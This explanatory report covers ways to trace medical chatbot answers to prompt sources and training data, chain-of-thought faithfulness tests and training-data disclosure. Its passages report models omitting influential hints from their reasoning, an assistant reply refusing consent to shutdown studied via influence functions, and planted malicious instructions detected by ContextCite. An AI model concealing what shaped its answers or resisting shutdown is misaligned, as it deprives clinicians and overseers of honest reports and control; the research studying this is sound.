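The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of source i. A weight of zero means including the sentence made no difference, and a large positive weight means the statement depended on it.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted weights for the 98 sentences of a prompt using only 32 subsets of those sentences. Normally, 32 observations couldn't determine 98 weights. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and LASSO, the fitting procedure, penalises large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. The number of subsets needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

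The researchers tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news stories to summarise. They measured how far the statement's log-probability fell after they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the ranking of new random subsets. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on both measures. The alternatives included removing sentences one at a time and ranking them by similarity to the statement. Attention weights, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the next, worked nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi.

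ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. Its runs can be done in parallel, and one set covers every statement in the answer. A hospital wouldn't use it for every question, but it could use it to check a sample of answers or a disputed answer.

ContextCite's scores can also help check whether the sources support an answer. When the researchers gave Llama only the highest-scoring sentences and asked whether its answer followed from them, it distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than when it had the whole text. In another test, they hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. This could help products that search the open web.

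Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear formula fails when many sources contain the same information. The example of the label and the review supports this. An ordinary linear fit to those four probabilities gives both passages a large weight, which improves on the one-at-a-time test. But it also predicts that the sentence has a probability of about 60 per cent with only one of the passages, when the true figure is 88 per cent. An auditor can detect this error by leaving a few subsets out of the fit and comparing the formula's predictions for them with the actual probabilities.

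A second weakness is that ContextCite can give a source too little credit for statements that follow from earlier ones. If the model first writes "The label gives 2.5 mg for a clearance of 15 to 29" and then "She should take 2.5 mg", ContextCite keeps the first sentence in place while it scores the second. The first sentence already contains the dose, so the label may get almost no credit for the recommendation. Deleting single sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain, for instance when "this dose" refers to a dose named in a deleted sentence.

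### Faster methods

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation these tests require. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up one-at-a-time removal by reusing stored computations, testing groups of sentences before single ones, and running the tests on a smaller model instead of the original. Using a smaller model requires care in medicine, because one that never learned the dose rule may depend on the label where the large model does not. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns which parts of the network's attention best predict the effect of removals. It reports attributions about as good as those of earlier methods with much less computation, and it can also trace a statement to the model's written reasoning.

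Unlike the first two methods, the one in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes with a guarantee of accuracy. It assigns each token a dial that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (switched off). One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that developers use in training, shows how the answer's score responds to a slight turn of each dial. That isn't enough to predict the effect of switching a token off completely, so the method estimates the remaining effects by turning many dials at once in random combinations.

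An error of about ε requires on the order of √(log(1/ε)) ÷ ε runs, however long the prompt is, and the researchers prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", meaning that the complicated interactions between tokens fade quickly enough. The researchers found behaviour consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on a small retrieval task. Stability has not yet been shown in the models that hospitals use.

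The guarantee also covers only the effect of removing one item at a time. Even a perfect estimate would be close to zero for the label and for the review.

### The model's written reasoning

Many products show a kind of explanation that is much easier to produce, the chain of thought that the model writes before its answer. To test it, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. When the model changes its answer to that option, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

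The best-known test of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, though both models are now old. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that included it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced it.

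Young repeated the design with 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning texts that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The average was 53.9 per cent for hints in which the user suggested an answer, as a doctor does by typing "I was thinking of apixaban".

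A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they had recognised, but the final answers may omit acknowledgements simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final explanation misses many of these acknowledgements. The percentages are also uncertain. In related work, Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

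Reasoning can be unfaithful without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions, such as when a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Medical tests

Two 2026 studies examined medical reasoning using questions from MedQA, a set modelled on the US licensing exam. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 per cent of these deletions changed the answer.

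Afolabi and colleagues conclude that many of the stated reasons came after the decision. Some probably did, but the duplicate problem applies to patients' symptoms as well as to documents. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. Several of these clues point to the same rare syndrome, so a model could use them all and still give the same answer after one was removed. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their test gives a lower bound.

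They also report that deletions improved answers more often than harmed them. They compared the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers. Accuracy across all the questions fell slightly for all three models.

In a more worrying experiment, the same researchers added a hint to the prompt, a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74 per cent of the time, Claude 80 per cent and Gemini 85 per cent. Claude's explanation mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. When the hint went unmentioned, a doctor who read only the explanation would have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the false hint.

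Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models, most of them small or older, to name the clinical concepts behind each answer to 150 questions. They then removed one concept at a time from the question, and the answer changed in 23.3 per cent of cases. The rate was lower for correct answers (21 per cent) than for incorrect ones (40 per cent), which the researchers call a paradox. This may be because easy cases contain many clues, so the model gets them right and removing one clue doesn't change its answer.

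When the questions were reworded as a control, the model MiniMax changed its answer 14 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when a concept it had named was removed. For that model, then, removing concepts had no clear effect beyond ordinary instability. A more useful result for clinicians is that pairs of models agreed on 81 per cent of answers but shared only about 9 per cent of the concepts they named. If two chatbots recommend the same drug, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that their reasons are sound.

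*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, notes that the study by Afolabi and colleagues was small and used only multiple-choice questions. It recommends testing faithfulness by changing the inputs, as these studies do, rather than only grading the explanation. It also recommends extending the method to free-text diagnosis.

### Why incomplete reasoning can still help

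Critics of the hint experiments argue that the experiments set the wrong standard. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one such reply, which argues, according to its title, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model that received a hint may also have worked through the medical argument it wrote down. In that case, the text leaves out the hint but describes steps the model actually took.

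Baker and colleagues at OpenAI have made a related argument about monitoring. According to Young, they distinguish a strict requirement, that reasoning text exactly mirror the model's computation, from a weaker one, that it correlate with the behaviour a monitor is meant to catch. Reasoning text can fail the strict requirement and still be highly informative. Researchers at two leading developers therefore treat the text as evidence, and neither group's results support reading it as a full account.

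This makes the text more useful to a doctor for finding mistakes than for ruling them out. If the reasoning about the 79-year-old woman lists her weight as 95 kg and her chart has 65, the doctor has found an error to correct, regardless of what else happened in the network. But even if all the facts are correct and the steps are sensible, something the text doesn't mention may have decided the answer.

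### What an outside user can test

Most of the precise methods need more access to the model than a hospital has. ContextCite requires the probability of a fixed sentence under many versions of the prompt, but a chat product shows only text. Methods based on attention or backward passes need the network itself. A hospital that connects its own software to the model through an API can at least control the prompt. Afolabi and colleagues ran all their tests this way.

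| Test | Through a chat window | Through an API, with the hospital's own search | By the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove a fact about the patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add a false hint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask two opposite questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove or alter a cited passage | Only if the user supplies the documents | Yes | Yes |
| Measure the probability of the original sentence | No | Only if the provider supplies it | Yes |
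| Run ContextCite | No | Only with those probabilities | Yes |
| Use attention or backward passes | No | No | Yes |

A user who can't see the model's probabilities can count answers instead. Suppose a pharmacist asks the dose question 20 times with the label in the prompt and gets 2.5 mg in 18 of the answers. If she also gets it 17 times out of 20 without the label, she has no evidence that the model used the label. If she gets it only three times without the label, the model clearly did use it. Twenty runs can't detect small effects, though. Even if none of 20 answers gives a certain dose, the model might give it up to about 14 per cent of the time.

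A doctor could ask the model opposite questions in separate sessions, such as whether apixaban is safer than warfarin for this patient and whether warfarin is safer than apixaban. If the model answered "yes" to both, that would show that the wording of the question influenced the answers more than the evidence did.

A buyer can reasonably ask the vendor, for example, to run a removal test on 200 stored answers. For each answer, the vendor would group overlapping passages, remove the group containing the cited passage, and regenerate the answer, then count how often the drug or dose changed. The vendor should repeat the test for each new version of the model, since a change in training can alter how much the model relies on what it retrieves.

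## Tracing an answer back to training data

If a pharmacist deletes the apixaban label from the prompt and the model still recommends 2.5 mg, the model probably learned the dose in training. Training-data attribution methods try to find which documents it learned the dose from. They start from the question of how the output would differ if certain examples had been absent from the training data.

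The question can be answered only if it specifies the output, the training examples and a measure of change. For the 79-year-old woman, one such question is how likely the model would be to answer her doctor's prompt with "2.5 mg twice daily" if the developer had left out every copy of the apixaban label but otherwise trained the model in the same way.

### Why retraining costs too much

The developer could train that second model and compare the two, but one run would not be enough, and a run costs about $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3 model. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can behave quite differently, as *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) points out. A fair comparison therefore needs several models trained with the label and several without.

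Researchers can score every document instead of one by training many models on random parts of the data and fitting a linear formula to the results, much as ContextCite does with the sentences in a prompt. Park and colleagues write that accurate scores may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Ten thousand runs at the price of Olmo 3 would cost $27.5 billion. Even checking a cheaper method against retraining takes hundreds of runs, according to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), so researchers have done it only with fairly small models.

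### The influence estimate in a toy case

An influence function uses only the finished model to estimate the result of retraining. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and five blood pressure readings are enough to show how it works: 120, 130, 140, 150 and 210.

The simplest model of these readings has one adjustable number, θ, and predicts the same pressure for everyone. The loss, or penalty, for a reading x is ½(x − θ)². Training means finding the θ with the smallest average loss. This θ is the mean of the readings, 150. Without the 210 the mean is 135, so removing that reading lowers the prediction by 15.

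The influence estimate gets close to this without recalculating the mean:

1. Find the gradient, the slope of the loss on the reading 210 at the current θ. It is θ − x = 150 − 210 = −60. The minus sign means that a higher θ would fit this reading better, so the reading pulls θ upwards.
2. Find the Hessian, the rate at which the slope of the average loss changes as θ moves. It measures how firmly the data hold θ in place, and here it is 1.
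3. Divide the gradient by the Hessian and reverse the sign. The result, 60, is how fast θ rises as the reading gets more weight.
4. Multiply by the change in weight. Each reading has a weight of one fifth, so removing this one changes θ by 60 × (−1/5) = −12.

The estimate is 12 instead of 15 because it uses the Hessian for all five readings. Removing the 210 leaves only four readings to determine θ, which lowers the Hessian to 0.8, and 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15. With 5,000 readings, the error would be negligible.

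A language model has billions of weights instead of one θ, but the formula is the same. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the influence of a training example z on an output f as

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing z from the N training examples then changes f by about −influence ÷ N. L is the loss on the example, which is high when the model gives its text a low probability. The gradient ∇L is a list with one slope for each weight, showing how hard the example pulls on that weight. The Hessian H is a table of how each slope changes when each weight changes, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, replaces the toy case's division by 1. f is usually the log-probability of the answer, and ∇f shows which weights the answer depends on. An example scores high if it pulls on those weights.

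The derivation assumes that there is one best setting of the weights and that training reached it. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, because they have many equally good settings and developers usually stop training early. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a modified Hessian that always has an inverse. With this change, the estimate describes how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the example better while keeping its weights and outputs close to what they were. They concede that influence functions match actual retraining poorly. They checked their estimates against this adjustment instead and left open how well it reflects what happens in training.

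### Scaling it to language models

The largest model Grosse and colleagues studied at Anthropic has 52 billion weights, so its full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They replaced the Hessian with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent. For each layer, it needs only two much smaller tables, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the error signals coming back. In tests on small networks and an 810-million-weight language model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older method and much faster.

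Tracing an answer also requires the gradients of the training texts, and computing one for every text would take about as much computation as training the model, for each answer studied. Grosse and colleagues tried a keyword search that kept only the 10,000 most similar texts, but this misses any influential text with different wording. As an alternative, they compressed the gradients of many answers, held them in memory together, and compared them all with each training text in a single pass. They scanned about 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, a small part of the training data, so they probably missed some more influential than any they found.

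Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, shrinks the gradients themselves. It multiplies each one by a table of random numbers, which leaves a much shorter list but roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. It then applies a formula much like the one above and averages the scores over several models trained on random parts of the data. To test TRAK, the researchers trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset and checked whether its scores predicted how the outputs would differ. TRAK did about as well as the method that needs thousands of models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But the task is hard, and on a standard set of small photographs the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was about 0.36, where 1 would be perfect.

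*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) covered the entire pre-training data of a model with 8 billion weights, the first time this had been done at close to this scale. The data contained 365 million passages, or about 160 billion tokens. Olmo 3 trained on more than 30 times as much text. The paper's method, TrackStar, randomly shrinks the gradients and applies corrections that stop long or repetitive texts from scoring high on every question. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

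Their work also shows that a method can fail badly when it has many more candidates to search. In their tests, TRAK scored 0.40 at finding a sentence that states a given fact among about 300 candidates, on a scale where 1 means the right sentence always comes first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001.

### Influential documents often don't state the fact

A doctor who asks where a dose came from probably expects to see a document that contains the dose. Park and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend most on such documents. They fine-tuned a small language model on short encyclopaedia texts and selected questions that it answered correctly only afterwards. Then they retrained it without some of the texts and tested it on those questions again. Accuracy fell by 12 per cent when they removed the texts labelled as stating the facts, and by 10 per cent when they removed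 those that a keyword search ranked highest. It fell by 34 per cent when they removed the texts ranked highest by TRAK, a method that estimates how much each training text influences a model's output.

It seems odd that a model could still answer most of the questions after losing every text that states the answer. Some of the labels may be wrong, but Park and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large gap. The model may also combine facts, for example that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. Or it may learn a pattern, so that a text about Bulgarians from Bulgaria helps it answer that people from Korea are called Koreans.

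Chang and colleagues found the same gap in a much larger model. For 5,415 factual questions, they used each method to retrieve the ten best passages from the whole training text. They then gave the finished model one more training step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Questions with a fact-stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
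|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Semantic search | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The last column somewhat favours TrackStar, because its gradients come from the finished model and so predict the effect of this kind of extra step. A passage that changes the model at the end of training may have had a smaller or larger effect when it was first used in training. Park's experiment avoids this weakness by removing the texts and retraining, but it used a model with only 300 million weights.

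Some of the passages that TrackStar ranked highest show what the model might have learned from them. The model correctly answered that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name, so the model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about another man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other top passages were unrelated, such as a description of a video-game podcast for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

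A model can guess a dose this way too. If it has rarely read about apixaban in severe kidney disease, it might halve the usual dose because labels for many other drugs do so. If the guess is right, a reviewer can easily find a document that supports it and would have no reason to suspect the model never learned the rule. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models got larger and trained for longer, so the gap may be narrower in today's larger models, though it remained in the largest one they tested.

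Grosse and colleagues found a related change as models got larger. They studied a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were about unrelated subjects. In the 52-billion-weight model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew tries to leave a lonely computer behind. The scene is a plausible influence on the reply, even though nobody would cite it as a source.

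A training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. A guideline that reads "give 2.5 mg if clearance is 15 to 29" puts the dose first, so it may do little to help a model infer the dose from the clearance.

### Matching the wording instead

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, avoid gradients altogether and search the training data for the exact words of an answer. Their tool works with the Allen Institute's open models, whose training data are public. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in five steps:

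1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence or splitting a word.
2. Keep the stretches made up of the least common words, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer as a whole.

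The search is fast because the software indexes the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a stretch of the answer, the software finds where that stretch would fall in the list and compares it with the entries on either side. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, tracing took an average of 4.46 seconds.

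The user sees the matching text highlighted and can open the documents beside it, often with the address of the original web page. If an answer contains the phrase "the recommended dose is 2.5 mg twice daily", a doctor can check whether the matching documents are drug labels or forum posts. Not every match is helpful. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance to the conversation at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

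Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer, as evidence for it or as a citation. The phrase about the dose could occur in thousands of documents, and the tool shows at most ten of them, chosen at random. The model may have learned the dose from texts with other wording and composed the phrase itself. A matching document might also be about a different drug, or might quote the phrase as an example of a common prescribing error.

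A missing match doesn't show that the model invented the phrase. Exact matching fails whenever the wording changes, for instance if the source uses the brand name Eliquis and the answer uses apixaban. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this effect in computer code where names had been changed. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's ranking score was 30 to 45 points below that of a rival method. Each new name split a long match into short pieces that many documents shared.

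Matches also tend to fall outside the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgments in several languages. Of the matched tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in its decision. Decisions are short, so a small share is expected. A drug name and dose are also short, so a doctor would probably see most of the highlighting in the general remarks around them.

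### How the methods do in tests

Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM to compare attribution methods on the same models and tasks. One task is tracing facts to training documents. Earlier versions of this task favoured keyword search because the question and the right document shared so many words. The researchers therefore altered the training documents to state consistent falsehoods, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google, so that shared words were less useful for finding the right document.

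Jiao and colleagues' results reversed the earlier ranking. With an 8-billion-weight model, keyword search placed 31 per cent of the relevant documents in its top 50, while the best gradient method placed 62.6 per cent. Their figures do not clearly support their conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat the simpler ones. A method that only compares the model's internal representations of two texts, without using gradients, reached 62.5 per cent, and the simplest gradient method reached 23 per cent, worse than keyword search. EK-FAC did not run at this size in their setup.

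In another task, the attribution methods had to find fewer than 100 harmful examples among 10,000 harmless ones. The researchers then added examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The methods often confused these with the harmful examples, which are similar in style but teach the opposite behaviour. The gradient method LESS fell from 0.63 to 0.37 on a score where 1 is perfect, while Llama Guard 3, an ordinary safety classifier, fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. Medical writing contains many similar pairs. For example, a warning against giving 5 mg in severe kidney disease shares most of its words with a recommendation to give it.

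No method was best on every DATE-LM task, and results also vary across other benchmarks. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. It also finds that redundant or distracting documents make attribution worse. Most gradient methods average over a whole document, so one decisive sentence in a long drug label may barely affect the label's score. Scoring tokens individually and combining the highest scores improved the results.

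A more basic criticism, made in *Under the Influence* (2026), is that many tests in earlier work on pre-training data never established where the model had learned what it was being asked about. A high-scoring text may merely share some other feature with the question. The paper therefore trains one model with a known set of examples and another without them, to confirm what the examples taught before testing an attribution method. *DataDignity* instead makes the source known by continuing a model's training on invented encyclopaedia articles, then asks questions about them, with look-alike documents added as decoys.

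In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make the strongest criticism, finding that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty over whether fine-tuning has reached a stable point, and the fact that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily come with a change in its behaviour. A better approximation would not solve this last problem. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise cites recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted training examples.

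In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a finished model slightly towards its own answer and slightly away from it, then look for the training texts whose loss changes most. They report better results than earlier methods, but still call the task "a fundamental open problem".

Developers could also exploit the disagreement between methods. If a patient sued over a bad recommendation, a developer could run several methods and present only a result that traced the recommendation to someone else's data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns about this kind of selection and argues that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture.

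### When there is no single source

Even if the estimates were exact, the question "which document did this come from?" might have no useful answer. For the eight answers whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted, no training text scored above 1, the level at which one extra copy of the text would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare. In a 22-billion-weight model, the top 1 per cent of texts, which is tens of thousands of documents in a scan of several million, accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the answer.

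A retracted paper in the training data therefore raises the same difficulty as overlapping passages in a prompt. Its own score could be close to zero because other texts repeat the finding. The developer would have to find all of them and remove them together.

### What a clinician can get now

A doctor can get none of this for a commercial chatbot. Gradient methods need the model's weights and training data, and text matching needs an index of the data. The developers of most leading models publish neither the weights nor the data. Liu and colleagues say their tool would work for any model whose provider has the full training data, so the companies could offer text matching if they chose to.

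With one of the Allen Institute's open models, a doctor can use the institute's online playground to trace an answer to matching text in the training data within seconds. The matches are most useful as leads. If a sentence about dosage also appears in a drug label, the doctor has found a document to check, though the copy in the training data may be out of date. If the only match is a sales page, the doctor has reason to look further. The tool only covers the text of the answer, so it doesn't show whether the model took the patient's kidney function into account.

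There is little evidence on how well the gradient methods work in medicine. The experiments by Park, Chang and Jiao used encyclopaedia facts, general web text and examples of harmful chat, and none traced a treatment recommendation. Grosse and colleagues also studied only pre-trained models, so their results concern how a model became able to give a reply, not how later training made an assistant more likely to give that reply than another.

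Tracing is most promising for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, because it has the data and training is far cheaper. If the model recommends doses that are too high, the hospital could use an attribution method to find suspect records, remove them, and repeat the fine-tuning to see whether the doses change. This tests the effect of removing the records directly, so the hospital doesn't have to trust the attribution scores. Jiao and colleagues similarly removed the 30 training examples that LESS ranked as most harmful, and the retrained model behaved more safely.

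Developers could use the methods in the same way. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about training data, and that it is particularly useful for explaining why some data help. If a vendor offers a hospital a list of "influential training documents" for an answer, the hospital should ask which method produced it, whether a different kind of method gave a similar list, and whether anyone retrained the model without those documents.

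## Finding out whom the training data represent

A developer that can't trace an answer to individual documents may still be able to describe its training data as a whole. The 79-year-old woman's doctor would want to know how many older women with failing kidneys are in those data, but will rarely get a number because developers publish little about their data. A generative product also draws on several collections that represent different people, so the doctor may need to ask for more than one number.

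### Four populations behind one answer

A hypothetical product uses a model that a large developer trained on web text and a smaller company fine-tuned on the records of 12,000 patients with atrial fibrillation from two hospitals in Boston. The product searches American and European guidelines. The smaller company tested it on 400 cases from a clinic in Arizona.

| Layer | Whom it represents | What a useful description counts |
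|---|---|---|
| General pre-training text | People who write, and the people they write about | Tokens by language, country, type of site and year, and the share that is medical |
| Medical fine-tuning data | Patients whose records or images the company obtained | Patients by age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis, hospital and year, with the share of missing values |
| Retrieval collection | Patients in the studies behind the documents | Documents by country, language and date, with the patients each study included |
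| Validation cases | Patients, real or invented, in the test | The same counts as for fine-tuning, with results for each group |

The patients described in pre-training text can't be counted in the usual way. Fifty websites may copy one striking case report, while a trial of 18,000 people may appear as a single table. A large amount of text about a group therefore doesn't mean that many of its members were studied, or that the text is accurate.

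A company can also describe one layer truthfully and still leave a buyer with the wrong idea of the others. "Tested on a diverse population" might be a fair description of the Arizona clinic, but it doesn't describe the Boston records. A gap in one layer matters less if another layer fills it. For example, if the search reliably returns the apixaban label, the model can find the dose rule for severe kidney disease even if the Boston hospitals treated few such patients.

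### What a useful description contains

The most thorough standard for describing health data is STANDING Together, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, set out in 29 recommendations. Eighteen are for the people who create a dataset and 11 for those who use it to build or test AI. The documentation should cover, among other things:

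- where the data came from, such as routine care or a trial, in which places and over what period
- how many individuals there are, and how to tell them apart if one person has several records
- which groups are present, which are missing, and why
- whether patients reported attributes such as ethnicity themselves or someone else assigned them
- the share of entries marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say"
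- how much data is missing, and whether some groups have more gaps than others
- who or what produced the labels, such as diagnoses, and how these might be biased
- changes over time in the patients, in treatment or in how hospitals measured things

The period that the records cover can matter as much as which patients they include. Records from 2005 to 2010 would contain thousands of people taking warfarin and almost nobody taking apixaban outside a trial. A model fine-tuned on them might favour warfarin because it appears more often in the records, rather than because of the patient's kidney function.

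More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the recommendations, and panels voted on each item. In the three online rounds, an item was dropped only if at least 75 per cent of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item met that threshold. A smaller meeting later removed three. The recommendations are a good record of what experts want to know, but the experts' agreement doesn't show that hospitals choose better software when they have this information. Alderman and colleagues say they want to prompt inquiry rather than provide a checklist, and they advise treating missing documentation as a limitation in itself.

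The doctor needs to know how many patients share a particular combination of age, sex and diagnosis, which separate totals can hide. Suppose the company reports that 52 per cent of its 12,000 patients are women, 18 per cent are over 75 and 5 per cent have severe kidney disease. The records could contain anywhere from none to 600 women over 75 with severe kidney disease. If the three characteristics were unrelated, there would be about 56 such women, but kidney disease becomes more common with age, so the true number is probably higher. Finding it requires a count of the combined group.

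Unknown values leave a similar gap. If the company records 5 per cent of patients as Black and 30 per cent as "unknown", the real share could be anything from 5 to 35 per cent. A company that drops the unknowns without saying so would report 7 per cent, which looks more precise than it is.

If developers publish such figures, they usually do so in a model card, a short structured document on a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, unveiled a draft template for these cards in October 2024 and released it free of charge the following January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. For each measure of fairness or safety, CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* has fields for the goal, the result, its interpretation, the type of test, the testing data and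 the reasons for the validation process.

The page for CHAI's *Applied Model Card* still labels the card's versions as drafts. Its completed example is for a product from Aidoc that flags bleeding in the brain. That example gives little guidance to the maker of a chatbot, whose base model came from another firm and was trained on trillions of tokens.

A second template, *Model Facts* (2025) from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), has a line for who conducted external testing, so a buyer can see whether the seller was the only tester. According to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, the institute added fields to match the 31 source attributes that the US certification rule required from January 2025. A company can fill in a field on either template with "proprietary" or a vague phrase, so a buyer should check whether the entries give numbers.

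### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of disclosure for the general models underneath most products. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers searched public documents for information on the other six. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time.

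Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its data, such as which datasets it licensed and what it paid. Five concern the data itself: its size, its mix of languages and subject areas, whether outsiders can access it, and whether they could rebuild it. The table lists six of the companies and the share of indicators each one met.

| Company and model | Acquisition of data | Properties of data |
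|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Eight of the 13 companies met none of the five indicators on properties. No indicator concerns the age, sex, ethnicity or health of the people in the data, so a company could score 100 per cent without knowing any of these. Even IBM's perfect score would therefore be of limited use to the woman's doctor.

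The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of this fall comes from a harder test, since the researchers tightened several indicators and kept only nine of the old ones unchanged. But part of it reflects a real drop in disclosure, since Wan and colleagues report that some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If a medical exam was in the training text, a high score on it may partly reflect memorization. The same uncertainty counted against the mammography tool in FDA's guidance, and it also affects the general models that medical products depend on.

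The companies' documents for newer models are no more specific about whom the data represent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists public web pages, third-party data, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who agreed, and synthetic text among its sources. It doesn't give the amount of each or describe the populations involved.

Even for AI medical devices, which are regulated, public summaries often omit basic facts about patients. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the summaries for 692 devices that FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6 per cent reported race or ethnicity, and 81.6 per cent did not report the ages of the people studied. The companies may have given FDA more information, but hospitals can't use it if they don't have access to it. The summaries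 also mostly describe the patients in the tests, so they contain even less information about the patients in the training data.

### What European and Californian law requires

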